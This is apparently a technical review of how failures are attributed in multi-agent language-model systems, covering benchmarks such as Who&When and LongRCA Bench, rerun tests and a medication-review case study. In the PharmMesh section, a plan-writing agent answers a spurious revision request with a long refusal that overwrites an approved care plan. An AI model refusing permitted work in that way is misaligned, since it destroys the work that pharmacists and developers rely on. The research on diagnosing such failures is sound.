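Arranging the log before any tracing begins helps a model find the decisive step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of the same logs from the part of Who&When with shorter runs. With the raw log, Claude Opus 5 found the decisive step in 46.4% of runs. Grouping an agent's consecutive steps into one block, without changing a word, raised this to 48.8%. Adding a summary of what each block received, what it produced and which earlier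 errors it inherited raised it to 52.0%.

In the full method, one model builds a graph to suit each run, and a second model follows the links and opens the original steps to check them. This method reached 55.2%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 gained far more from the simple grouping, rising from 20.6% to 48.4%, so a better layout can partly make up for a weaker model.

### Following how the error changes

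Tracing backwards from a failure finds everything that fed into it, including sound steps and mistakes that later agents corrected. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, adds a second pass, in which a language model goes through the relevant steps in the order they happened and labels each one as introducing, passing on, changing or correcting an error. Xie and colleagues' equation instead uses rates of spread.

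In the chest-pain trace, step 2 introduces the error, step 3 turns it into a treatment plan, step 4 passes it on and step 5 exposes it. EMFA keeps at most two of these steps as candidates. It gives priority to the earliest uncorrected error, but a later step can also qualify if it includes an important decision, as step 4 arguably does with its approval. The model then predicts whether a small repair to each candidate would have prevented the failure. Here both repairs would work, so a further rule selects step 2, which introduced the error.

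EMFA uses a model to predict what would have happened after the repair, without running the case again. If the model wrongly treats heparin as safe for a patient with a torn aorta, it may predict that correcting step 2 would have made no difference.

EMFA also searches separately for loops, in which agents keep attempting the same thing without progress. On the shorter runs, it found the decisive step 50.0% of the time with this search and 33.3% without it. In a simulated medical team, a loop might be three rounds in which a coordinator asks for the same missing test result and the agents answer from general knowledge.

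### Trained locators

Other researchers train a model on failed runs with known causes, so that it learns to recognise the decisive step. One such model is AgenTracer, a language model with eight billion parameters. Its developers established the causes by replaying runs with corrections or by inserting faults, according to Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) in *ASCon*.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is much smaller. It first converts each step's text and its agent's identity into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. One network processes the sequence forwards and backwards, and another compares every step with every other. StepFinder then gives each step a score that combines how suspicious its content looks, how abruptly the run changes there, and a bonus for coming early. It selects the step with the highest total.

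StepFinder's penalty for lateness rises evenly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last, and is multiplied by 0.4 in the setting for shorter logs. In the chest-pain trace, this puts step 1 ahead of step 2 by 0.1 and ahead of step 4 by 0.3. Unless the content scores outweigh this lead, StepFinder will identify the harmless inhaler error as the cause of the failure.

ASCon adds a description of each agent's behaviour over the whole run. It also processes the steps before and after a suspect step separately, because the earlier steps show the information that step was based on and the later ones show its effects. On 790 test runs similar to its training data, ASCon identified the right agent in 81% and the right step in 63%. On Who&When, without retraining, it identified the right agent in 46% and the right step in 20%. Accuracy would probably drop similarly if a hospital used a locator trained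 on software and web tasks.

ASCon's scores were more useful on Who&When as hints for another model. When Jiang and colleagues gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro along with the log, the model's step accuracy rose from 22% to 43%.

### Accuracy on Who&When

Who&When has two parts. The *algorithm-generated* part contains 126 runs by teams that a program assembled for each task, with about nine steps on average. The *hand-crafted* part contains 58 runs of 5 to 130 steps by Magentic-One, a system with a fixed set of agents. Chen and colleagues report that in the original 2025 tests, a model given the whole log identified the right agent in 51–54% of runs and the right step in 12.5–13.5%.

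The table gives published results from comparisons by Liao and colleagues and by Bakish and colleagues, whose own method is listed as AIG. "Answer shown" means the method received the correct answer to the task.

| Method and model | Answer shown | Algorithm-generated: agent (%) | Algorithm-generated: step (%) | Hand-crafted: agent (%) | Hand-crafted: step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
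| Whole log, GPT-4o | No | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| Whole log, Opus 5 | No | 67.2 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | No | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| AIG, Opus 5 | No | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 76.8 | 52.0 | 77.6 | 29.3 |
| AIG, Opus 5 | Yes | 67.2 | 52.0 | 62.1 | 27.6 |
| FAMAS, Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 55.6 | 23.8 | 62.1 | 41.4 |

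On the shorter runs, GPT-4o located the step less often than random choice. Later methods have done considerably better. Without being given the correct answer, AIG found the step in 86 of the 183 runs it processed across both parts (47%), and EMFA found it in about 82 of 184 (45%). Each named the right agent in about 69% of runs.

Much of this progress came from better models. When given the whole log to read, GPT-4o found 12.5% of the steps across both parts and Opus 5 found 39%. But EMFA reached its 45% with GPT-4o, so a good procedure can do nearly as well with an old model. It did worse with three newer open models, finding about 40% of the steps on the algorithm-generated part, perhaps because its developers had tuned their prompts for GPT-4o.

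Only rows with the same entry under "Answer shown" are directly comparable. CHIEF's headline scores come from the setting where it receives the answer. Without the answer, its step accuracy on the algorithm-generated part was 6 points lower. AIG found four fewer steps there with the answer than without it, a difference that could be chance. *CoLFA* (2026), a method from November, receives the answer on Who&When but not on LongRCA Bench, while *BLADE* (2026) withholds it from every method it compares. FAMAS has the best step accuracy on the hand-crafted part, but it is the only method that reruns each failed task many times.

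Small score differences on the hand-crafted part mean little. EMFA scored 32.8% there, and AIG and CHIEF scored 29.3%, a difference of two runs. Published scores may also be hard to reproduce. Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF's released code with Opus 5 and, without giving it the answer, found that it identified the step that caused the failure in 19% of the hand-crafted runs, but CHIEF's developers had reported 29% with an older model.

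*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on part of the benchmark. With simple prompting, Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of hand-crafted runs and Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39%. But those percentages correspond to a test set of only 28 runs, so they can't be compared with results for all 58.

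### Longer logs

Zhang, Feng and colleagues built LongRCA Bench to test whether these methods work on longer runs. It contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps each, from software repair, command-line work, travel planning, customer services and website tasks. The decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of the runs more than 100 steps follow it. In one travel-planning run, an agent treated the price of one night as the cost of two. Later agents corrected another mistake in the budget but not this one.

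With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the five existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found the right step in 3–13% of these runs, compared with 30–36% on Who&When. The runs differ in task as well as length, so length alone may not explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues' own method reached 24.1%. It summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and retrieves their original text. It then adds the instructions the agents had received, so that the model can judge whether those instructions already contained an error.

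The same method named the responsible role in 51.1% of runs, only 10.8 percentage points more than the 40.3% that would come from always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task. On a sample of 200 runs, stronger models raised its accuracy in identifying the responsible step to between 30% and 32%.

People also find this hard. When two annotators independently examined the same long run, they named the same role 66% of the time and exactly the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Experts resolved the disagreements before publication and removed 60 ambiguous or poorly supported cases, but the labels still depend a good deal on judgement. A method that matched 40% of the labelled steps might be about as reliable as one careful reader.

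### Information that the answers leave out

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information or because they do not use it in their answers. They examined seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model processes a log, it produces *activations*, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to identify the decisive step using the activations at the end of each step.

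On the shorter runs, the probes identified the decisive step in 37–48% of cases. The models' own answers were correct in 11–24% of cases, using the best of three prompting methods for each model. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the figures were 48% and 14%. The researchers also located the parts of each model that attend most to the failing step and strengthened their influence on the parts that produce the answer, which raised the accuracy of the models' answers to 22–38%.

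The activations therefore contain useful information that is missing from the answers. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the probes were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models were not. A probe can learn patterns in the benchmark, such as where decisive errors usually occur, without representing anything about their causes. A fair comparison would test the probes against a classifier given only each step's position.

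The gap may also be smaller in current models. With simple prompting, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 found about half the steps that caused failures in the same test runs, slightly more than the best probe.

### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

In a run with four agents and 40 steps, a random guess has a one-in-four chance of picking the right agent and a one-in-40 chance of picking the right step. An agent usually acts several times, so a method can identify the right agent but pick the wrong turn. In one analysis by Bakish and colleagues, 76% of Sonnet 4's wrong answers on raw logs still named the right agent.

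Some papers therefore also count near misses. AIG came within three steps of the decisive error in 84% of the algorithm-generated runs. In a nine-step log, however, always guessing the fifth step would be that close for seven of the nine places the error could be. A near miss is more useful in a log of 150 steps, where it narrows the search to a few messages.

In medicine, blaming a step even one away from the actual error can lead to the wrong fix. In the chest-pain trace, the fix for step 2 is to improve how the system reads reports. A developer who blamed step 3 instead would try to fix a cardiology agent that reasoned correctly from what it received.

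### Position as a misleading cue

Decisive errors tend to come early in some systems, because an early plan shapes everything that follows. A method for locating errors can exploit this, but it may be learning a pattern specific to the benchmark. In the clearest example, AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of 550 synthetic runs, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4, but position alone was enough to rank the right step first in 87.3%.

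The program that generated these runs placed 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3 and only 10% at step 7 or later. A method that always named one of those two steps would have been right at most 60% of the time, so the shape of the synthetic runs must have contained other clues to the location. Wang argues that early errors also do the most damage in real systems, but acknowledges that the method wrongly favoured earlier steps when errors occurred late.

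The cue does not work for every system. In Chen and colleagues' collection, the failure steps of Magentic-One and a software agent were mostly early, while those of the automatically assembled teams were spread over the whole run. Language models that read a log can make the opposite error, picking a late, visible symptom instead of its origin.

StepFinder's bonus for early steps modestly improved its accuracy on Who&When. Without the bonus, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 27.0% on the algorithm-generated part and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the hand-crafted part. The bonus could reduce accuracy for a medical team that records careful specialist analyses first and makes its mistakes later, when the coordinator merges them.

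Deliberately inserting errors gives more certain labels, but the inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. *ReCast* (2026) describes how 12,326 failed runs were produced for Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The inserted error is almost certain to be decisive, since the run had succeeded without it. The runs are short, however, averaging fewer than eight steps. One label is also not always enough, because some of these runs have several acceptable answers (*DeFA*, 2026).

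### What changes in a clinical consultation

None of the results on Who&When, LongRCA Bench or Chen and colleagues' traces comes from a clinical consultation. AgentTrace comes closest, with 60 synthetic healthcare runs in which a triage agent, a specialist, a pharmacist and a coordinator handle a case. However, its main results pool these runs with runs from nine other fields. The healthcare runs are also simpler than a discussion among specialists, because the agents act in a chain and each run contains one inserted error.

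The formal definitions assume that one agent acts at a time. In MedAgents and ReConcile, several agents first analyse the case separately, and the order of their analyses in the log may reflect only which call finished first. If three agents vote and two are wrong, correcting either error would change the majority. Both errors are therefore decisive, and the rule of selecting the earliest one is arbitrary. If all three are wrong, no single correction changes the result.

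The second situation is common, as the first votes in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment showed. An attribution method would have to identify the smallest set of votes whose correction changes the outcome, here any two of the three. It should also report that the agents shared a model and an input, since these are the more likely targets for repair.

Agents also repeat claims from round to round. If a radiology agent states in each of three rounds that the aorta is intact, the first statement is the natural choice for the step that caused the failure, and EMFA has a similar rule for loops. But correcting that statement may not prevent the failure, because the agent still has the same report and may misread it again in the next round. For one system that works by debate, the benchmark used in *BLADE* labels an agent and a round instead of an exact step. That suits a consultation better, though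 a persistent misreading is the agent's error in every round.

The outcome, Z(τ), must also be 0 or 1, which works for a question with an answer key but not for a patient whose diagnosis is still uncertain. For such patients, a better measure would be how much a correction raises the probability of a good decision, but someone would still have to judge which decisions were good.

Responsibility in a team is often shared. In the chest-pain trace, the radiology agent misread the report and the checking agent approved the mistake. The developer, who does not appear in the log, had designed the coordinator to work without the original findings. LongRCA Bench partly accounts for shared responsibility by scoring the role and the step separately, so the responsible role need not be the one that wrote the decisive step. However, it still allows only one responsible role and one decisive step.

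The cause may also lie outside the team. If the referral letter left out the patient's warfarin, every agent may have worked correctly from an incomplete record. A method that must return an agent and a step will still return them, and the hospital may then change a prompt that was not at fault. For clinical use, the method would also have to be able to identify the patient record, the role prompts or the design of the handoffs as the cause.

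Bakish and colleagues warn against treating the output of such a method as definitively assigning blame. It is safer to use it as a shortlist of steps to check. StepFinder's three highest-ranked steps included the decisive one in about 60% of the algorithm-generated runs and 30% of the hand-crafted ones. A clinician could compare three steps with the original record fairly quickly, but would have to keep reading if none of them explained the error.

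## Correcting a suspected cause and running the case again

A method that analyzes a failed run and identifies the decisive error predicts that the run would have succeeded with that step corrected. A developer can test this by making the correction and letting the agents continue. Nearly all the evidence on such tests comes from web research, mathematics, software and office tasks rather than medicine.

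### The rerun test

In the chest-pain trace, the radiology agent wrote at step 2 that the aorta was intact, although the CT report described a tear. To test whether this statement caused the wrong diagnosis, a developer would:

1. Restore the run to the point just before step 2, with the same models, prompts and inputs.
2. Replace the false statement with "The CT report describes a tear in the aorta."
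3. Let the cardiology agent, the checking agent and the coordinator continue on their own.
4. Repeat this many times, because their answers vary.
5. Run the case equally often from the same point with the false statement left in.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the unchanged runs a placebo and score a correction by the difference:

repair = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

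Here t is the step, a′ is the corrected action and aₜ is the original one. Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is the number of continuations for each action (five in the study).

The correction must not contain the answer. If the developer replaced step 2 with "This is an aortic dissection, so do not give heparin", the run would probably succeed, but that would show only that the later agents can follow an instruction. Canale and Soulis allow a single replacement action and delete any free-text explanation attached to it, so a diagnosing model cannot pass the solution to the agent.

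Restoring the run can also be difficult. Canale and Soulis used a simulated back office for an online shop, where the same actions always have the same results. Their program checked that every restored observation matched the recording exactly. A simulated medical team that searches a live laboratory system may get a newer result when the case is run again. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats whether a restored state is good enough to analyse as a separate question.

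### What one success is worth

Suppose a developer wrongly suspects the harmless inhaler error at step 1. Even with nothing changed, 30% of reruns from step 1 reach the right diagnosis, because the radiology agent sometimes reads the report correctly the second time. If the developer corrects the inhaler error and reruns the case once, the run has a 30% chance of succeeding and making the inhaler error look like the cause. A developer who tested four harmless steps once each would have a 76% chance of at least one such false confirmation (1 − 0.7⁴).

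Repeated runs with a comparison separate the two suspects. These numbers are invented:

| Correction | Right with the correction | Right with nothing changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, the inhaler | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5 points |
| Step 2, the CT report | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 80 points |

The margin of error is roughly 29 points for the inhaler correction and 19 for the CT correction, so only the CT correction has a clear effect. Unchanged runs from step 2 also do worse than those from step 1, because they keep the false statement instead of letting the radiology agent try again. Each correction therefore needs to be compared with unchanged runs from the same step.

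A single success after a correction is stronger evidence when unchanged runs rarely succeed. Suppose the developer gives a suspected step a 25% chance of being the cause, and correcting a true cause works 90% of the time. If unchanged runs succeed 30% of the time, one success raises the probability that the step is the cause to 50%, and three successes in three runs raise it to 90%. If unchanged runs succeed only 3.5% of the time, the average for the failures that Canale and Soulis kept, one success raises it to about 90%. The developer can't know which rate applies without running the unchanged case.

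Restoring the history exactly does not remove this variation. In one web task in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three attempts started from identical histories and produced three different unsupported answers. *VERSE* (2026), which tests repairs to software agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. If replays succeed 30% of the time without a repair, the chance that both succeed by luck is 9%.

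A rerun test can also miss real causes. When either of two errors is enough to cause the failure, as for the patient with failing kidneys, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, so the developer has to correct both in the same run. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) includes a Shapley estimate for steps that interact like this, which averages a step's effect over every possible order of corrections. With two such errors, only the second correction turns the failure into a success. Each error is corrected second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit.

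### How often corrections work

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole procedure. It splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task, since agents often make a new plan when the old one stalls. For each attempt, a language model generates a possible explanation of what went wrong and rewrites either the coordinator's plan or one of its instructions. *DoVer* then restores the run to the point of the change and continues it three times.

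After the edit, 17.6% of attempts succeeded on two sets of harder research questions, 27.5% on easier questions and 49.0% on mathematics problems. For comparison, the researchers had the model criticise and revise the final answers of 26 failed runs from one of the harder sets, but this repaired none. Correcting an error near its origin therefore seems to work better than asking the model to revise its final answer.

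These rates count every success after an edit, without subtracting the successes that unchanged reruns would have produced. This matters most for the mathematics problems. The agents had solved about 91% of the 2,400 problems on their only attempt, and they may normally solve some of the 214 they failed. Canale and Soulis guarded against this by keeping only tasks that an agent failed in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely solved when restarted without a correction.

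Ma and colleagues count a suspected cause as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed after it is corrected. They validated 15–16% of the suspected causes on the harder questions and 35% on the easier ones. An edit with no effect would pass this test 22% of the time if unchanged runs succeeded 30% of the time, and 3% of the time if they succeeded 10% of the time.

Many of the tests gave no clear result, mostly because the agents did not carry out the edited instruction. This happened in 58–67% of attempts on the harder questions. In one, the coordinator told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three previously inconclusive cases became solvable. A medical equivalent would be telling a radiology agent to re-examine a scan when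 it receives only the written report. The rerun would fail even if the misread scan was the true cause.

Ma and colleagues also found that some of the labels used to score attribution methods are uncertain. They reviewed 29 cases from the Who&When benchmark and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14, often because the agents had made several attempts with a different error in each. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Some of the low scores in failure attribution may therefore be due to uncertain labels.

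In ReplayRCA, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failed runs, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Every model failed to repair the same five runs. Any correction that works counts towards the score, wherever in the run it is made. In the chest-pain trace, correcting any step from 2 to 5 would count, so a successful repair identifies a place to intervene, which may not be where the error began.

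A model that explains failures well may still be poor at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs step by step, without knowing the outcome, and let them replace at most one action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five supervisors tested live, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

### Hints during a simulated consultation

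Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, tested live interventions in a medical setting. Like Hassan and colleagues in their study of biased prompts, they simulated a doctor-patient dialogue followed by a conversation with one specialist, rather than a team meeting. Despite the title, the interventions were hints written by another agent, not a person.

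The doctor agent stated its best diagnosis after every turn. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each diagnosis was to the previous one, and defined a *fault point* as a turn where the similarity was in the lowest tenth of all turns. If a consultation had several fault points, they used the one with the largest change. A fault point is a sudden change in diagnosis, which is not necessarily an error. For example, a change from "muscle strain" to "heart attack" after an abnormal heart tracing counts as a fault point even though the reasoning is sound.

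At the fault point, the extra agent suggested a specialty and a narrower category of disease. The suggestion was either right or wrong, and was given with or without reasons. According to the paper's summary, correct interventions improved accuracy by up to 40%, and wrong or biased ones reduced it by up to 6%. The effects were smaller in the main comparison, where accuracy was 50% without a suggestion, 56% with a correct one, 60% with a correct one plus reasons, and 48% with a wrong one, whether or not it came with reasons.

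The correct hints nearly gave away the answer. The agent that wrote them received the true diagnosis and was instructed never to state it, but also to suggest "the correct diagnosis with its subcategory". For a patient with an epidermoid cyst on the neck, the hint was to consider dermatology, specifically cysts of the skin. A clinician who already knew that much would have little need for the system. The gain shows that the doctor agent can use a good hint, but it doesn't show that the agent would recover if someone only pointed out a mistake.

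The gain of up to 40% seems to come from small tests with a baseline of only 19%. In one of them, correct hints with reasons at three fault points raised accuracy to 60%, but wrong hints also raised it, to 36%. The baseline is doubtful because the paper gives 25 cases for this test, and no whole number of cases out of 25 makes 19.0%. Four out of 21 does, and another experiment in the paper had 21 cases, so the baseline may belong to a different group of patients.

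The possible harm is larger than the 6% figure, which matches the result of one test of biased hints, where an overconfident suggestion lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. In another test, with 25 cases, wrong hints during the patient interview lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%.

An appendix describes a larger test on 1,061 scenarios, with hints that named only a specialty and always came just before the specialist consultation. Accuracy was 25.4% without a hint, 30.2% with the correct specialty and reasons, and 29.7% with the wrong specialty and reasons. Almost all of the gain therefore came from receiving a reasoned suggestion, whether or not it was correct. A placebo, such as the neutral message "Please reconsider your diagnosis", would show how much of the gain comes from the interruption alone. To show that the fault points themselves matter, the researchers would also need to give the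 same hints at randomly chosen turns in the same cases.

### A register of failures in a medication review

PharmMesh, a system of six agents that drafts medication reviews for a pharmacist, is an example of repair during development. One agent prepares the patient's data, one retrieves evidence, one writes the care plan, one audits it against regulatory rules, one looks for objections, and one coordinates. The agents run on models from different providers. In February and March 2026, the developer kept an *escape register*, a permanent list of failures with the presumed cause and repair of each.

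The register has 31 entries, of which 21 are closed, five are fully or partly open, three are deferred, one was rejected and one was moved to the development plan. Two of the closed entries turned out to be faults in the test cases, not failures of the agents, and needed no new check. The evidence for the repairs comes from 81 runs on four synthetic patients.

One failure began when the agent writing the care plan left out one of a patient's ten drugs. The omission led to revisions that passed through four later agents, changed the clinical content at each stage, and lengthened the run from the usual 11–13 minutes to 41.2. The developer added a program that gives the agent a list of every active drug before it starts writing, with an instruction to address each one. In later runs, the plans covered all the drugs on the first attempt.

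Another failure began when the software that read the auditing agent's report added status messages to the list of clinical violations. The system then sent the plan back for revision although there was nothing to correct. The writing agent replied with a refusal of 4,821 characters, which overwrote an approved plan of 91,479 characters. A program now filters out the status messages, and another rejects any revision less than half as long as the previous draft and restores the earlier text. No revision triggered this length check in the 81 runs, so the only evidence that it works comes from reading the code.

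The third case is the most instructive for simulated teams because an improvement caused the error. The system colour-coded each patient's urgency, based largely on whether the objecting agent disagreed with the plan. One patient was an 86-year-old taking warfarin and digoxin, a heart drug that is toxic at slightly too high a dose. The writing agent eventually produced such a good plan for this patient that the objecting agent had nothing to criticise, so the system changed the colour to green, the lowest urgency, even though the laboratory results were badly out of date.

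The colour was supposed to describe the patient, but the objecting agent had judged the plan. The same error affected the case of an 82-year-old with digoxin poisoning, whose symptoms included confusion and yellow-tinted vision. The objecting agent agreed with the plan in 6 of 16 runs, and that agreement alone would have made this patient green too. An agent assigned to dissent is therefore a poor safeguard if its lack of objection is treated as evidence that the patient is safe.

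### Replacing judgement with fixed checks

The developer's usual remedy was to move a decision from a model to an ordinary program, which always gives the same output for the same input. In the simplest example, a model had given one patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another, so a program now calculates it from the date of birth. An earlier version of that program existed, but no agent had been using its result.

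To check urgency, a program searches the patient's record for warfarin or digoxin, an excessive drug level or clotting result, interacting drugs, and words that suggest poisoning or bleeding. One worrying finding makes the patient at least yellow. An excessive level with symptoms makes the patient red, whatever the agents conclude. The rules can raise the urgency but never lower it.

Of the 29 checks, 11 work from the patient's record and do not depend on what the agents write, unlike the lineage graph, which compares each new claim with claims already accepted. The other 18 examine the agents' output or values derived from it.

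*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* describes SAFE-AI, a system with a similar division of labour. It uses a language model only to extract facts from the chart, and fixed rules then determine whether a safety event occurred. Using a program to calculate doses prevented several false overdose reports in cases where the chart mentioned the same dose twice. But if the model fails to extract a dose, the program's total will be wrong.

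Fixed checks cover only what their author anticipated. The urgency rules in PharmMesh cover two drugs, and rules for opioids and sedatives were still pending. The thresholds are also sharp: a digoxin level of 2.0 with symptoms makes a patient red, while 1.9 with the same symptoms guarantees only yellow, even though poisoning can occur below 2.0 when potassium is low, according to the project's own notes. The documentation also gives two versions of the rule for red, one of which requires an interacting drug. A program applies whichever version someone coded and doesn't flag the conflict.

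Checks that search for words do not test what the text means. If a patient on a blood thinner is confused after a fall, one check requires the final text to contain a word such as "hemorrhage". A plan that recommends an urgent head scan passes, but so does one that says hemorrhage is unlikely and recommends sending the patient home. A full-length revision that left out the warfarin would also pass the length check.

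Model judgement also caught a problem that the fixed rules missed. A 62-year-old awaiting a higher dose of a blood pressure drug had laboratory results that were 24 days old. The rules alone rated the patient green, and the rating changed to red only because the objecting agent disagreed. As the title of *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* states, the risk that remains under rule-based supervision depends on both the model and the rules, so a developer who changes the model has to test the checks again.

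### Four patients, 81 runs

The developer found failures in the cases of the four synthetic patients, wrote checks to prevent them, and tested the checks on the same four patients. Passing those tests shows that the checks work on the cases they were designed for. Three of the four patients take warfarin or digoxin, the only two drugs the urgency rules cover.

Repeating the runs measures how much the system's output varies for one patient, but not how patients differ. If a system handled 81 randomly chosen patients correctly, we could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 4% of similar patients. With four patients, the same calculation only puts the failure rate below 53%, no matter how many times each case is repeated. Even that limit is too optimistic here, because the four were not chosen at random and the developer had already adjusted the system to them.

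The tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. In the last set of runs, all four patients were red, so a program that always answered red would have produced the same result. A run passed if it satisfied the project's own programmed checks, so a danger that no check covered could not count as a failure.

Real records would introduce errors that the synthetic ones cannot. For example, the test cases lack the field that shows whether a patient still takes a drug, so nobody could test whether the agents confuse current and past prescriptions. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) evaluated a different medication-review system on real primary care data from Britain's National Health Service, and they knew of no earlier evaluation of that kind. A fair test of PharmMesh would run records from new patients, each many times with a check switched on and equally often with it off, and have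 pharmacists judge the plans without knowing whether the check was on.
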